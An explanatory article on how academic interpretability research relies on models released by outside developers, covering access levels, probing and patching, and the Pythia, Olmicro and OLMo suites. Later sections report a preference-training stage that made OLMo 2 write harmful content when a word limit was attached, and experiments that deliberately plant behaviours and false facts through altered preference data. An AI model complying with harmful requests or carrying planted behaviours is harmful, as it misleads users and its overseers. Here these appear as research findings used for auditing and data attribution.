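# How university interpretability research depends on models and tools released by outside developers

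## What interpretability research needs from a model

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by finding the internal computations that produce it. The network learns these computations in training, so even the people who built it mostly do not know what they are. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) say researchers understand how a network makes decisions when knowing its mechanisms lets them predict what it will do, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it better.

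Interpretability research requires access to a network's internals. Few university groups can afford to train a large language model, so most study models that companies and nonprofit organisations release. Releases differ in what they contain, so an experiment that is routine on one model may be impossible on another.

### Language models, weights and activations

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula converts the logits to probabilities by dividing e^z, where z is a token's logit, by the sum of e^z over the whole vocabulary. To generate text, a sampling program uses these probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Researchers can also use the probabilities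 to score a passage that the model did not write, by multiplying the probability of each token given the tokens before it (in practice, by adding the logarithms).

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and a large model has many billions of them. Together with the code, they determine what the model computes, and they normally stay fixed while people use the model. Activations are the intermediate values the model computes while processing a particular input, so they change with every prompt. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token has a long list of activations that passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to the values in the list. The model computes the logits from the list that leaves the last layer.

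Training starts from random weights and adjusts them a little at a time over a very large body of text. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved partway through. Post-training follows this initial training, and in it the developer teaches the model to follow instructions, reason or refuse.

### The basic operations

The simplest way to study a model's activations is to record them. To test whether a model's activations encode that a sentence is in the past tense, a researcher can run a few thousand labelled sentences through the model, save the activations at some layer, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from them. If the probe does well on new sentences, the information is present at that layer. If the probe is linear, meaning it only takes a weighted sum of the activations, its weights also define a direction for the concept in the space of activations.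 Sharkey and colleagues warn that a probe finds a correlation, so its success doesn't show that the model uses the information.

To find out what the model uses, researchers change its activations and watch the output. In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, copy some activations from one run into the other, and see how the answer changes. For example, if patching activations from "the capital of Italy is" into the run on "the capital of France is" moves the answer from Paris towards Rome, the patched component carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. The experiment doesn't test for anything the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer should be a city. Researchers can also delete a component's activations (ablation) or add a direction to them throughout a conversation to push the model's behaviour one way (steering).

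A successful patch shows that a component matters on the prompts tested, but claiming to have found the whole mechanism requires further assumptions. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) lists these, including that the chosen components account for all the causal pathways and that the patch does not activate a parallel circuit that is normally dormant. One example it gives is a well-known study of ten attention heads (components that move information between tokens) in GPT-2 Small, which did not state the assumption that these heads account for every pathway.

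Patching is also slow, because each patch typically needs its own run of the model. Researchers can use gradients to estimate the effects of patches faster. A gradient measures how fast a chosen output would change if an internal value rose slightly, and backpropagation, the procedure used in training, computes the gradients for all the internal values in one backward pass. Multiplying the difference between two prompts' activations by the gradient gives an estimate of the patch's effect. Two ordinary runs and one backward pass are then enough to estimate the results of thousands of separate patches. The estimate assumes that the output changes in proportion to the change in activations, which is sometimes a poor approximation.

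Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, which makes raw activations hard to interpret. Researchers therefore train a small second network, most often a sparse autoencoder, to express the activations as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large set, called a dictionary. To train this network, they must run the original model on a large amount of text and record its activations.

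All of this works on a finished model, but studying how the model developed requires a record of its training. With a series of checkpoints, a researcher can repeat the same probe or patch at each stage to see when a mechanism appears and whether it comes before or after the ability it is supposed to explain. With the training data, they can check whether it contains a sentence the model produced, or use gradients to estimate which training examples contributed most to a particular answer.

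The most demanding operation is to retrain the model with one thing changed, such as leaving out one category of text or presenting the same text in another order. This comes closest to a controlled experiment because everything else stays the same. Even changing the random seed, which sets the starting weights, is informative. If a circuit appears in one run but not the next, it is an accident of that run, and researchers can learn little from it about language models in general.

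### Four levels of access

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, interviewed AI researchers about the access their work required and surveyed what published safety research had used. Interpretability was among the areas that needed the most access, because it often requires inspecting and modifying a model's internals. Studies that measure what a model can do could mostly be done by prompting the model and reading its answers. Some of the researchers had dropped projects on behaviour that only the most capable systems show, because they lacked access to a suitable model.

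In practice, researchers outside the company that developed a model have one of four levels of access to it. A closed model may return only text, or text with some token probabilities. Anyone can download the final weights of an open-weight model, but usually not its training data or checkpoints. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, training code and checkpoints.

| Operation | Text only | Text with token probabilities | Open weights | Fully open |
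|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observing answers to prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scoring a text of the researcher's choice | No | Seldom | Yes | Yes |
| Reading activations | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Changing activations | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Taking gradients | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Training a dictionary | No | No | Yes, on substitute text | Yes, on the model's own training text |
| Comparing checkpoints | No | No | Only if the developer published more than one stage | Yes |
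| Tracing behaviour to training data | No | No | No | Yes |
| Retraining with one thing changed | No | No | Only further training of the final weights | Yes, given enough computing power |

Some developers also let customers fine-tune a closed model (train it further on their own examples) through the programming interface. Customers see the model's answers change but learn nothing directly about its weights.

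Token probabilities have become harder to get from closed models. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, checked which ones return them. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 returned probabilities for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. GPT-5 returned none, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return at most five, and only in some configurations. Google offered 20 with Gemini 2.5 Pro but withdrew the feature from Gemini 3.0 Pro onwards, and Anthropic's Claude models have never had it. Developers have at least one reason to be careful, because outsiders can use these probabilities to work out a model's size and details of its architecture, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

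Closed models that return probabilities usually give them only for the tokens they generate and a few likely alternatives. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) describes a method that needs the probability of a target text supplied by the researcher. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini do not report this, so the experiment instead compared the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first word of each model's reply to a question about whether the target was supported. Five of GPT-4o mini's results still had to be excluded because one of the two words was missing from the list of top tokens. The other closed models in the test gave no usable probabilities.

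Instead of reading a continuation's probability from the model in a single pass, a researcher can estimate it by sampling repeatedly, but this is less efficient (*Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, 2026). The difference can be large, since a continuation with a probability of one in 100,000 turns up about once in 100,000 samples.

The difference between open weights and full openness gets less attention, perhaps because the same websites list both kinds of model as "open". Writing on AI audits usually distinguishes black-box from white-box access, which obscures the same difference. White-box access typically excludes the training data, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, does not accept weights alone as open source.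 Version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition also requires the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

Interpretability research can require more than the definition does. The definition allows a developer to describe data it cannot share, and mentions checkpoints only as something a release might include. A researcher could therefore have a model that meets the definition but no training text to search and only one set of weights.

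### From research models to products

Anyone could download and study the leading language models of the late 2010s. Google published the weights of BERT in 2018 and OpenAI released those of GPT-2 in stages during 2019. Both became standard subjects for interpretability research, although OpenAI never released GPT-2's training text. In 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through a programming interface. In 2023 Bucknall and Trager described recent frontier releases as predominantly gated, citing GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, and attributed this to commercial concerns and a growing worry about misuse. Companies have since published the weights of many other models, but increasingly without the training data. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and found that models that disclosed their available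 training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Those figures include image generators and downloads by businesses and hobbyists, so they describe the open-model market as a whole rather than the models that interpretability researchers use.

### When a closed model will do

In March 2026, a group of researchers analyzed what scientists can reliably infer from a model when its developer withholds information about it. They identified three problems, including versioning and credit assignment. The versioning problem is that a developer can change or retire a hosted model, so a second team cannot be sure of repeating an experiment on the same system. The credit assignment problem is that an outsider cannot tell which part of a closed product produced a result. Besides the language model, the product may include software that adds instructions the user never sees, searches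 the web, draws on earlier conversations or filters the reply.

The information restriction problem is that a model's interface can leave out information researchers need. One example is a test of physical common sense in which a camper without a pillow stuffs an old sweater with something, and the experimenter wants to know whether the model assigns a higher probability to "leaves" than to "water". The model's top prediction may be neither word, so the text it generates may not show which is more probable. Asking the model which word makes more sense tests its ability to answer questions instead, which tends to favour larger and more heavily fine-tuned models.

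For some purposes, a model's text output can substitute for access to its internals. Hsiao used language models to grade other models' writing and found that, on the newest GPT models, the confidence a model stated in words held up better on subjective tasks than a score computed from token probabilities. Hsiao could not verify why the stated figure carried so much information, because those models' internals are inaccessible. The figure is still usable for grading, but research on the mechanism behind it requires access to the internals.

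The March 2026 analysis concluded that closed models are generally unsuitable for evaluating models, comparing them or interpreting them. On evaluation there is room for argument, and the case weakens if a developer guarantees a frozen version and explains what surrounds the model. For mechanistic work there is hardly anything to argue about. The researchers knew of no closed model that gives outsiders its internal states, and none since GPT-3 and a contemporary called Jurassic-1 that reports the probability of any token the user chooses. (The developer's own staff face no such limits.)

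They did allow exceptions. A single success by a closed model proves that some system can do a task, even if nobody can repeat the result, and it can serve as a rough upper bound for more open models. A closed model can also supply a solution that people can check independently, such as a mathematical proof, whose validity does not depend on its source. Researchers who study how people use AI systems, or what harm the systems do, should generally look at the ones in use, most of which are closed.

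The researchers advised against choosing a closed model over an open-weight one solely because of its high reported performance. This is sound advice for someone comparing benchmark scores, but it is of little help to the people Bucknall and Trager interviewed, who had questions about behaviour that the available models did not show.

According to the same analysis, open weights are enough for evaluation and comparison and for many questions in interpretability, though not all. Research on how training data shape behaviour may also need the data, checkpoints and gradients, and several training runs with different random seeds make the conclusions firmer. Missing data can mislead even researchers who aren't studying training. If a model saw a puzzle and its answer during training, it may recall the answer instead of working it out. In that case, a team using activation patching to find a reasoning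 circuit will be tracing how the model recalls the answer. Ruling this out requires searching the training text, which is possible with the most open releases, including Pythia from the nonprofit EleutherAI, OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI, and SmolLM from Hugging Face.

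## Pythia and the study of how models learn

Pythia is a suite of 16 language models that EleutherAI released in 2023 for research on how models change during training and as they get larger. EleutherAI trained the models under matched conditions so that researchers could compare them. They come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (weights). EleutherAI trained each size twice, once on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and once on a copy of the Pile without its near-duplicate documents.

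*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) credits Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, with supplying the computing. Its 13 authors came from EleutherAI, several companies and universities including Yale, Cambridge and Amsterdam. Training one model of each size took 136,070 processor-hours on Nvidia A100s, including 72,300 for the largest model, which has 12 billion parameters. The team trained four such sets because it used two versions of the data and later repeated the whole suite to correct some inconsistencies. A university group could perhaps train the smallest model, which took 510 processor-hours.

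### What the design holds constant

If a large model memorises more of its training text than a small one, but the two trained on different text, the cause could be the text rather than the size. Researchers had this problem with EleutherAI's earlier GPT-Neo models, which they often treated as a suite even though the models had trained on slightly different data in different orders. All eight Pythia models in a set trained on the same data, so different training text can't explain why one memorises more than another.

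The models also processed the data in the same order. Each training step covers about 2.1 million tokens at every model size, so by step 50,000 the smallest and largest models have trained on exactly the same documents. A difference between them at that point can't come from one having trained on a relevant passage earlier. In the first version of the suite, three of the sizes used batches twice as large, and the two largest models followed a different schedule for shrinking the weight adjustments during training. EleutherAI didn't expect these differences to affect its findings much, but it retrained the whole suite to remove them and reran its analyses to check.

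Each Pythia model has 154 checkpoints. One holds the random starting weights, ten come from steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and the rest come from every thousandth step up to 143,000. EleutherAI also published the tokenised data and a script that reconstructs each batch, so a researcher who sees a model's behaviour change between two checkpoints can list the text it processed in between. Without the script, the researcher would know what the full training data contained but not which parts the model had processed by a given checkpoint.

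The second set of models is for studying the effect of repeated documents. Removing near-duplicates shrinks the Pile to about 207 billion tokens, so these models go through it roughly one and a half times to reach the same total of 300 billion. Comparing the finished models from the two sets therefore mixes the effect of removing duplicates with the effect of a partial second pass. Researchers can avoid this by comparing checkpoints from before the second pass, which begins a little before step 100,000.

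The models still differ in more than size. Larger models are trained with smaller weight adjustments, as is normal, and the largest model's peak learning rate is about an eighth of the smallest's. Because all the models train on the same number of tokens, the smaller ones also get far more training for their size. The smallest processes about 15,900 tokens per parameter and the largest about 26, not counting the parameters that only convert tokens to and from the model's internal values. A difference between the two at the end of training could partly reflect this gap in training.

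Pythia also has only one training run per model size and dataset. Biderman and colleagues considered training each model with several random seeds but estimated that 25 seeds would cost about $10 million, or $400,000 for each set of eight models. They decided that training a single copy of each model was a better use of their computing resources.

### The first experiments on Pythia

The original paper included three case studies to show what the suite made possible. In the one on gender bias, the team took models of four sizes, went back to a checkpoint 21 billion tokens (7%) before the end of training, and resumed from there on the same text in the same order, but with feminine pronouns in place of masculine ones. They also retrained the 1.4-billion-parameter model this way over the last 21% of training.

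They then tested the models on WinoBias, a set of questions about which pronoun refers to a person in a given occupation. A score of 1 means the model always picks the stereotyped pronoun, and 0.5 means no bias. The change barely reduced general language ability. It lowered the WinoBias score at every model size, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model went from favouring the stereotype to favouring its opposite. Scores on a second bias test, CrowS-Pairs, also fell, but they were noisy throughout training, and the team could not tell whether the models or the test caused the noise.

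This is good evidence that pronouns in the training text affect the answers, since nothing else changed. It is weaker evidence that the models lost their stereotypes, because a model that always answered "her" would also score 0.5 on a test with equal numbers of stereotypically male and female occupations.

The memorisation study tested whether a passage's position in the training data affects whether the model memorises it. Several members of the team expected models to remember later text better, because less training follows to overwrite or absorb it. The team gave each model the first 32 tokens of every training sequence and counted the sequence as memorised if the model produced the next 32 exactly.

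If a sequence's position in the training data doesn't affect whether the model memorises it, the number of memorised sequences in a batch should follow a Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently at a constant average rate. The probability of finding n memorised sequences is λⁿe^(−λ)/n!, where λ is the average number per batch and stays the same throughout training. If the model memorised later text more readily, λ would rise over training and the counts would be more spread out than a single Poisson distribution allows. For the 12-billion-parameter model the Poisson distribution fitted very well, with or without duplicates. A developer therefore can't protect a sensitive document from memorisation by moving it to the beginning or end of the data. Biderman and colleagues suggested putting such documents at the beginning anyway, because the developer could then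 notice the memorisation before paying for the rest of the run.

The last case study measured how much a model's accuracy depends on how often the relevant terms appeared in its training data. One task was multiplication, with a first number from 0 to 99 and a second from 1 to 50. For each checkpoint, the team counted how often each first number had appeared in the training text up to that point. They compared accuracy on the most common tenth of these numbers with accuracy on the rarest tenth. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, for prompts with four worked examples.

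| Training step | 160 million parameters | 1 billion | 2.8 billion | 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| 39,000 | 7.0 | 11.8 | 33.6 | 29.0 |
| 65,000 | 4.0 | 12.8 | 34.4 | 47.0 |
| 91,000 | 11.2 | 11.0 | 46.4 | 58.0 |
| 117,000 | 4.0 | 11.0 | 66.6 | 72.4 |
| 143,000 | 8.6 | 12.8 | 66.0 | 75.6 |

Biderman and colleagues describe a phase change after step 65,000, when models with 2.8 billion parameters or more begin to show the effect. The multiplication figures look more gradual, since both of the larger models had a gap of around 30 points by step 39,000. Models with less than a billion parameters got few of the arithmetic answers right, which left little room for a gap, so their small gaps don't mean that they treat rare and common numbers alike. The team found a similar pattern on trivia questions, where accuracy improved with training mainly in the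 larger models.

### Circuits across training and size

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked inside the models, which none of these case studies did. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, they used Pythia to find out whether a model's mechanisms stay the same after they form. The answer matters to researchers studying a finished model, because developers often keep training models after release, and findings about a circuit are of limited use if later training replaces it.

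The team chose four simple tasks that researchers had already studied in other models. In one, the model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". In another, it completes the end date of a war with a year later than the start date. The other two test pronouns and verb agreement. For each task, the team looked for a circuit, a small part of the network that is enough to reproduce the model's behaviour. They used gradients to estimate the importance of every connection between components. They then looked for the smallest group of important connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance when all other connections carried activations from an altered prompt, such as one with the names swapped.

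The team repeated this across the checkpoints of models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Soon after 2 billion tokens, most of the models developed induction heads, which are attention heads that detect a repeated sequence and raise the probability of whatever followed it last time. Name-mover heads, which copy the right name in the John and Mary task, appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, as the models learned the task or just before. Each kind appeared after about the same number of tokens in small and large models.

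After that, a head that performed one function at one checkpoint might perform it weakly or not at all later in training, while other heads began to perform it. The overall algorithm stayed much the same, and it was similar in models of very different sizes, although larger models used more components to carry it out. A list of the heads in a circuit can therefore become outdated even though the description of what they do together remains correct.

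Tigges and colleagues conclude that circuits found in small models at the end of training can be informative about larger models and longer training. Their evidence is limited to tasks they chose because even small models can do them, and they left the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models out of the circuit search because searching them would have taken too much computing. In the original study of the John and Mary task, on GPT-2 Small, certain heads lowered the probability of the correct name, but Tigges and colleagues found that the same kind of head in Pythia helps by lowering the probability of the wrong name.

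Because the Pythia models share a data order, differences in data can't explain why one model develops induction heads before another. But when all the models develop them at the same point, the order of the text might be responsible, and only runs with other orders can settle that. Van der Wal and colleagues added such runs in *PolyPythias* (2025), with nine new seeds for each of five sizes between 14 million and 410 million parameters. Each seed changes both the starting weights and the data order. Training mostly followed a consistent course across the seeds, though some runs were outliers. The question remains open for the larger Pythia models, which still have one seed each.

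### Pythia in 2026

Researchers still use the suite. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, published in October 2026, uses 27 Pythia checkpoints and others from GPT-2, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3. Eleven of the 27 come from the first 512 steps, which make up less than 0.4% of training. The study uses no OLMo checkpoints between the starting weights and step 1,000. Pythia models reach step 1,000 after about 2.1 billion tokens, roughly when Tigges and colleagues saw induction heads appear, so the earlier Pythia checkpoints show the models before that happens.

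Another paper from the same month, *Closed Gates Leak* (2026), is about how neighbouring layers interact. A layer can cancel part of what the previous layer added to a token's activations. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, a measure of this damping rose from 0.023 to 0.361 over training, while the other influences in the analysis stayed small or nearly constant.

### What a Pythia finding can say about a current model

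Pythia is old by the standards of the field. Its models were each trained on 300 billion tokens, the same number OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020, whereas SmolLM3, with only 3 billion parameters, was trained on 11.2 trillion. Pythia's training data, the Pile, also dates from 2020 and is almost all English. The models handle at most 2,048 tokens at a time and have had no post-training. The largest one scores about as well as guessing on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and below 5% on GSM8K, a test of school-level math word problems.

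These limits rule out some subjects. Activation patching can't locate the mechanism for an ability that a model lacks, so researchers can't use Pythia to study how models solve hard problems. They also can't use it to study how models learn to refuse requests, because nobody trained it to do so.

For simpler mechanisms, a finding on Pythia is a reasonable first guess about a newer model. The guess is better if the mechanism forms early and appears at every size, as induction heads do. The frequency effect is harder to extend to newer models. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the gap between common and rare numbers was still growing when training stopped, and a number that is rare in 300 billion tokens may appear often enough in 10 trillion for a model to handle it well.

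The study of damping directly tests whether a Pythia result carries over to a newer model, because it also covers OLMo-1B, which trained on 3 trillion tokens. Damping grew in OLMo-1B too, but through a different mechanism. Unlike Pythia, OLMo-1B has gates, which are extra values that scale each neuron's output up or down. Early in OLMo-1B's training, almost all the damping (0.109 out of 0.112) came from neurons whose gates were open, much as in models without gates. *Closed Gates Leak* attributes 66% of the damping at the end of training to neurons whose gates were closed. A team with only Pythia would have correctly concluded that damping increases but missed most of the mechanism behind it in the newer design.

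Pythia is a standard transformer, in which every layer uses attention. Many newer open-weight models are hybrids that replace most of the attention layers with another kind of layer, so findings about attention heads apply to a smaller part of each model. Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* lists Qwen 3.5, Kimi Linear, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano and IBM's Granite 4 among these hybrids.

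### Olmicro

On 30 November 2026 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released Olmicro, a suite of five hybrid models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* presents the suite as Pythia's approach applied to a newer generation of models, and says researchers had asked for small, open models that would run on modest hardware.

The many good small models that already existed did not suit this purpose. PyTorchKR's *Olmicro* (2026), a Korean developer community's summary of the technical report, explains that most of them come as final weights only. Developers also trained the small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models partly to imitate a larger model, and that model's influence may be part of the reason if a bigger Gemma outperforms a smaller one. Fully open models with strong results, such as OLMo 3, start at about 7 billion parameters, which makes training experiments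 expensive.

In Olmicro, every block of five layers has four recurrent layers followed by one attention layer. An attention layer stores values for each earlier token and uses them directly, so its memory use grows with the length of the text. The recurrent layers, of a type called Gated DeltaNet, keep a fixed-size summary that they update with every token. Their memory use stays constant, but they have to compress the earlier text. Ai2 had tested the combination in OLMo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model. In its March newsletter, Ai2 (2026) reported that this model reached the same MMLU accuracy as OLMo 3 with 49% fewer training tokens.

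The 2.7-billion-parameter model has 30 layers, and only six of them contain the attention heads that Tigges and colleagues traced. Researchers can still patch or probe the activations between layers. But to explain how information gets from one token to a later one, they also have to work out what the recurrent layers keep in their summaries, which methods built around attention heads don't cover.

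Ai2 published 1,707 checkpoints along with the training data, code and logs. Training has three stages: the main stage, a second stage on 100 billion tokens of selected text, and a third on another 100 billion tokens that extends the length of text the models can handle to 64,000 tokens. According to PyTorchKR, the checkpoints include the internal state of the training program, but each stage starts from the weights alone. A researcher can therefore start a new version of the second stage from any main-stage checkpoint, for example with different text. The smallest model takes about a day to train on a single machine with eight Nvidia B300 processors, so some university groups could retrain it in full. The largest takes about a week on 16 such machines.

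The resulting models are much more capable than Pythia. On its own set of benchmarks, Ai2 reports an average of 56.5 for the largest, about level with SmolLM3, which was trained on more than twice as many tokens. The largest model is weaker than Qwen2.5 3B and Falcon-H1 3B on mathematics and code. Even the smallest model answers multiple-choice questions well above chance, so researchers can watch that ability develop in a model that takes little compute to run. A prediction based on the four smaller models came within 0.3 points of the largest one's average score, which suggests that the suite scales regularly.

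Olmicro doesn't replace Pythia in every respect. Its models train on 2,000 tokens per parameter in the main stage, so the largest processes 5.07 trillion tokens and the smallest 423 billion. A difference between the finished models could come from size or from the additional text. Comparing them at the same number of tokens doesn't fully solve this, because the smallest model would be near the end of its schedule and the largest near the start. Ai2 also saved checkpoints at least 1,000 steps apart, so there is no detailed record of the first few hundred steps.

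The release also still lacks post-trained models. In Ai2's own experiments, further training brought the largest model to 77.3% on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, and 35% on the 2026 edition of AIME, a harder contest. Ai2 released neither those models nor the code that produced them, so anyone who wants to study what post-training changes inside an Olmicro model has to do the post-training first.

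## OLMo and tracing behaviour back to training data

OLMo (Open Language Model) is Ai2's main series of fully open models. Unlike Pythia and Olmicro, the recent OLMo releases include post-trained models and their post-training data. A researcher who notices odd behaviour in one of these models can therefore look for its origin at any stage of training, from the first web pages to the examples of good and bad answers.

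### From OLMo to Olmo 3

Ai2 released the first OLMo in 2024, along with a training corpus of three trillion tokens described in *Dolma* (2024). OLMo 2 followed in November 2024 with models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, and Ai2 later added versions with 1 billion and 32 billion. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) lists the full training data, code, training logs and thousands of intermediate checkpoints as released with the weights. According to Ai2's *Language models*, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models were trained on up to 5 trillion tokens and the 32-billion-parameter model on up to 6 trillion.

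Olmo 3 (earlier versions were spelled "OLMo") came out in November 2025 in versions with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes three training stages that produce a base model, followed by three stages of post-training.

| Stage | Training data | Checkpoints released |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Dolma 3 Mix: 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and other text | Intermediate and final |
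| Midtraining | Dolmino Mix: 100 billion tokens, with more mathematics, code, questions and answers, and worked reasoning | Intermediate and final |
| Long-context extension | Longmino Mix: 50 billion tokens (7B model) or 100 billion (32B model), with many long documents | Intermediate and final (the base model) |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Dolci SFT: prompts with example responses to imitate | Model at the end of the stage |
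| Preference training | Dolci DPO: prompts with a preferred and a rejected response | Model at the end of the stage |
| Reinforcement learning | Dolci RL: prompts, many with answers that a program can check | Final model |

Ai2 stopped pretraining the 32-billion-parameter model at 5.5 trillion tokens. For midtraining, it trained two copies in parallel on 100 billion tokens each and merged them, so the model's training was not one continuous run.

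Post-training produced two main versions. Olmo 3 Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly. A December 2025 update to Ai2's *Olmo 3* added Olmo 3.1, which includes a 32-billion-parameter Instruct model and a Think model with 21 more days of reinforcement learning. For a third version, RL-Zero, Ai2 skipped the first two post-training stages and applied reinforcement learning to the 7-billion-parameter base model. Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, an account by a member of the team, explains that researchers can use RL-Zero to check whether gains from reinforcement learning depend on the base model's earlier training data. Experiments with random rewards on Qwen models had raised this question.

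### Searching the training text

The quickest way to look for the source of an output is to search the training data for the same words. Scanning trillions of tokens for every query would take far too long, so Ai2's search engine, infini-gram, uses an index called a suffix array. This is a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there, much as a dictionary sorts words, so all the occurrences of a phrase are next to each other. To find them, the program compares the phrase with the entry in the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain it, and repeats. About 43 comparisons are enough for a corpus of 5.9 trillion tokens.

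OLMoTrace applies this search to a model's whole response. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, presented it as a way to connect outputs to trillions of training tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. Split the response into tokens.
2. From each token that starts a word, find the longest run of text that also appears word for word in the corpus.
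3. Adjust the ends of each run so that it doesn't cut a word in half.
4. Discard any run that lies inside a longer one.

The program then retrieves the documents that contain the remaining passages and ranks them by relevance to the response. In one example, a short biography of the singer Celine Dion, the matches include her date of birth and a phrase about her win in 1988.

A match shows that the text is in the corpus, but the model may not have trained on it, because Ai2 publishes both its training mixes and the larger pools it drew them from. The pretraining pool has 9 trillion tokens, about 3 trillion more than the mix. If the match is in the mix, the model did process the passage, but the passage may have had little effect on the answer. A common phrase can occur in thousands of documents, and the model would probably still produce it if any one of them were removed. Copying is a much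 better explanation when the matching passage is long and unusual.

The lack of a match proves even less, since a model can learn from a document and express the content in other words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. Each new name splits a matching passage in two. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which seldom contain a changed name. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 29.7 to 45.3 points lower than another method on a 100-point measure of how high the true source ranked in the results. The fragments that still matched were so short that many documents contained them.

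### Comparing checkpoints

Comparing checkpoints from before and after a training stage can show when a behaviour appeared, even if nobody knows which text to search for. *Where do LLM values come from* gave Olmo 3 7B Instruct the same test of values after each stage. The base model was the least likely to refuse unsafe requests. Supervised fine-tuning made it safer, but preference training then reversed part of that improvement.

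Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri found a more specific change in OLMo 2 7B. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, published by the interpretability company Goodfire, they gave the checkpoints from before and after preference training harmful requests that included a formatting instruction. One request was for a message of no more than 50 words spreading false information about a competitor. The earlier checkpoint refused such requests, but the later one often complied. Both refused when the word limit was removed.

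This comparison traces the cause to one training stage, but that stage used 378,000 preference pairs. To find the responsible pairs, Xiao and Aranguri took 150 prompts to which the two checkpoints responded differently. They ran both responses to each prompt through the earlier checkpoint, averaged the activations for each response, and subtracted the refusal's average from the compliant answer's. The mean of these differences gave a direction in activation space that represents the change in behaviour. For every preference pair, they then subtracted the rejected response's average from the preferred response's, and ranked the pairs by how closely this difference aligned with the direction. In the highest-ranked pairs, the preferred response complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused.

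### Changing the data and retraining

A high rank shows only a correlation, so Xiao and Aranguri tested whether the pairs caused the behaviour by removing the top 30,000 and repeating the preference training from the earlier checkpoint. Harmful responses fell by 63% compared with a model retrained on the full data, with no loss on tests of mathematics, instruction following or excessive refusal. When they instead swapped the preferred and rejected labels on the highest-ranked pairs, harmful responses fell by 78%, but the mathematics score dropped slightly.

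Ai2 had generated the responses with 20 different language models, and the records released with the data list the model used for each one, so the team could also test removing data by model. Removing the data from the four worst models cut harmful responses by 84%. Once the direction was available, ranking the whole dataset took about 12 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor and cost roughly $30. A gradient-based ranking cost about $320 and a ranking by GPT-5-mini about $500. Both reduced the behaviour less than the direction-based ranking when the team removed many pairs, but more when it removed the fewest.

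Researchers can also use the release to add a behaviour on purpose. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) changed between 1.2% and 2.4% of the preference data for OLMo 2 1B and reran preference training from the released checkpoint. One version of the data favoured answers that mention Italian food, another favoured mentions of submarines, and a third contained false facts. The paper also trained the same behaviours into the model after Ai2's preference training, which anyone with only the final weights can do. It concludes that how interpretable such a test model is depends strongly on how it was trained. A method that finds a behaviour added at the end could therefore miss one learned during ordinary training.

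### Predicting what preference data will teach

The experiments above started from a behaviour that somebody had noticed. In a later Goodfire study, *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to predict such behaviours from the preference data before training. They used Dolci's 259,922 preference pairs for the Instruct models. The study was published in June 2026, and Ai2 wrote about it that September.

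The team first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci's example responses and trained a sparse autoencoder on its activations. They ran both responses in every preference pair through the model and recorded which latents were active. A latent scored +1 for a pair if it was active in the preferred response only, −1 if it was active in the rejected response only, and 0 otherwise. They grouped latents that tend to be active together, on the assumption that such a group represents a broader concept, and averaged the scores within each group. They also sorted the pairs into 512 clusters by the concepts that appeared in either response. For each combination of a concept and a cluster, they calculated

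Δ = average score inside the cluster − average score in all other pairs.

A large positive Δ means that the preferred responses in that cluster express the concept unusually often, so training should strengthen it there. The subtraction removes differences that appear across the whole dataset. If preferred responses are longer, for example, they will activate more latents on every subject. The team kept only combinations for which Δ had the same sign in both halves of the data.

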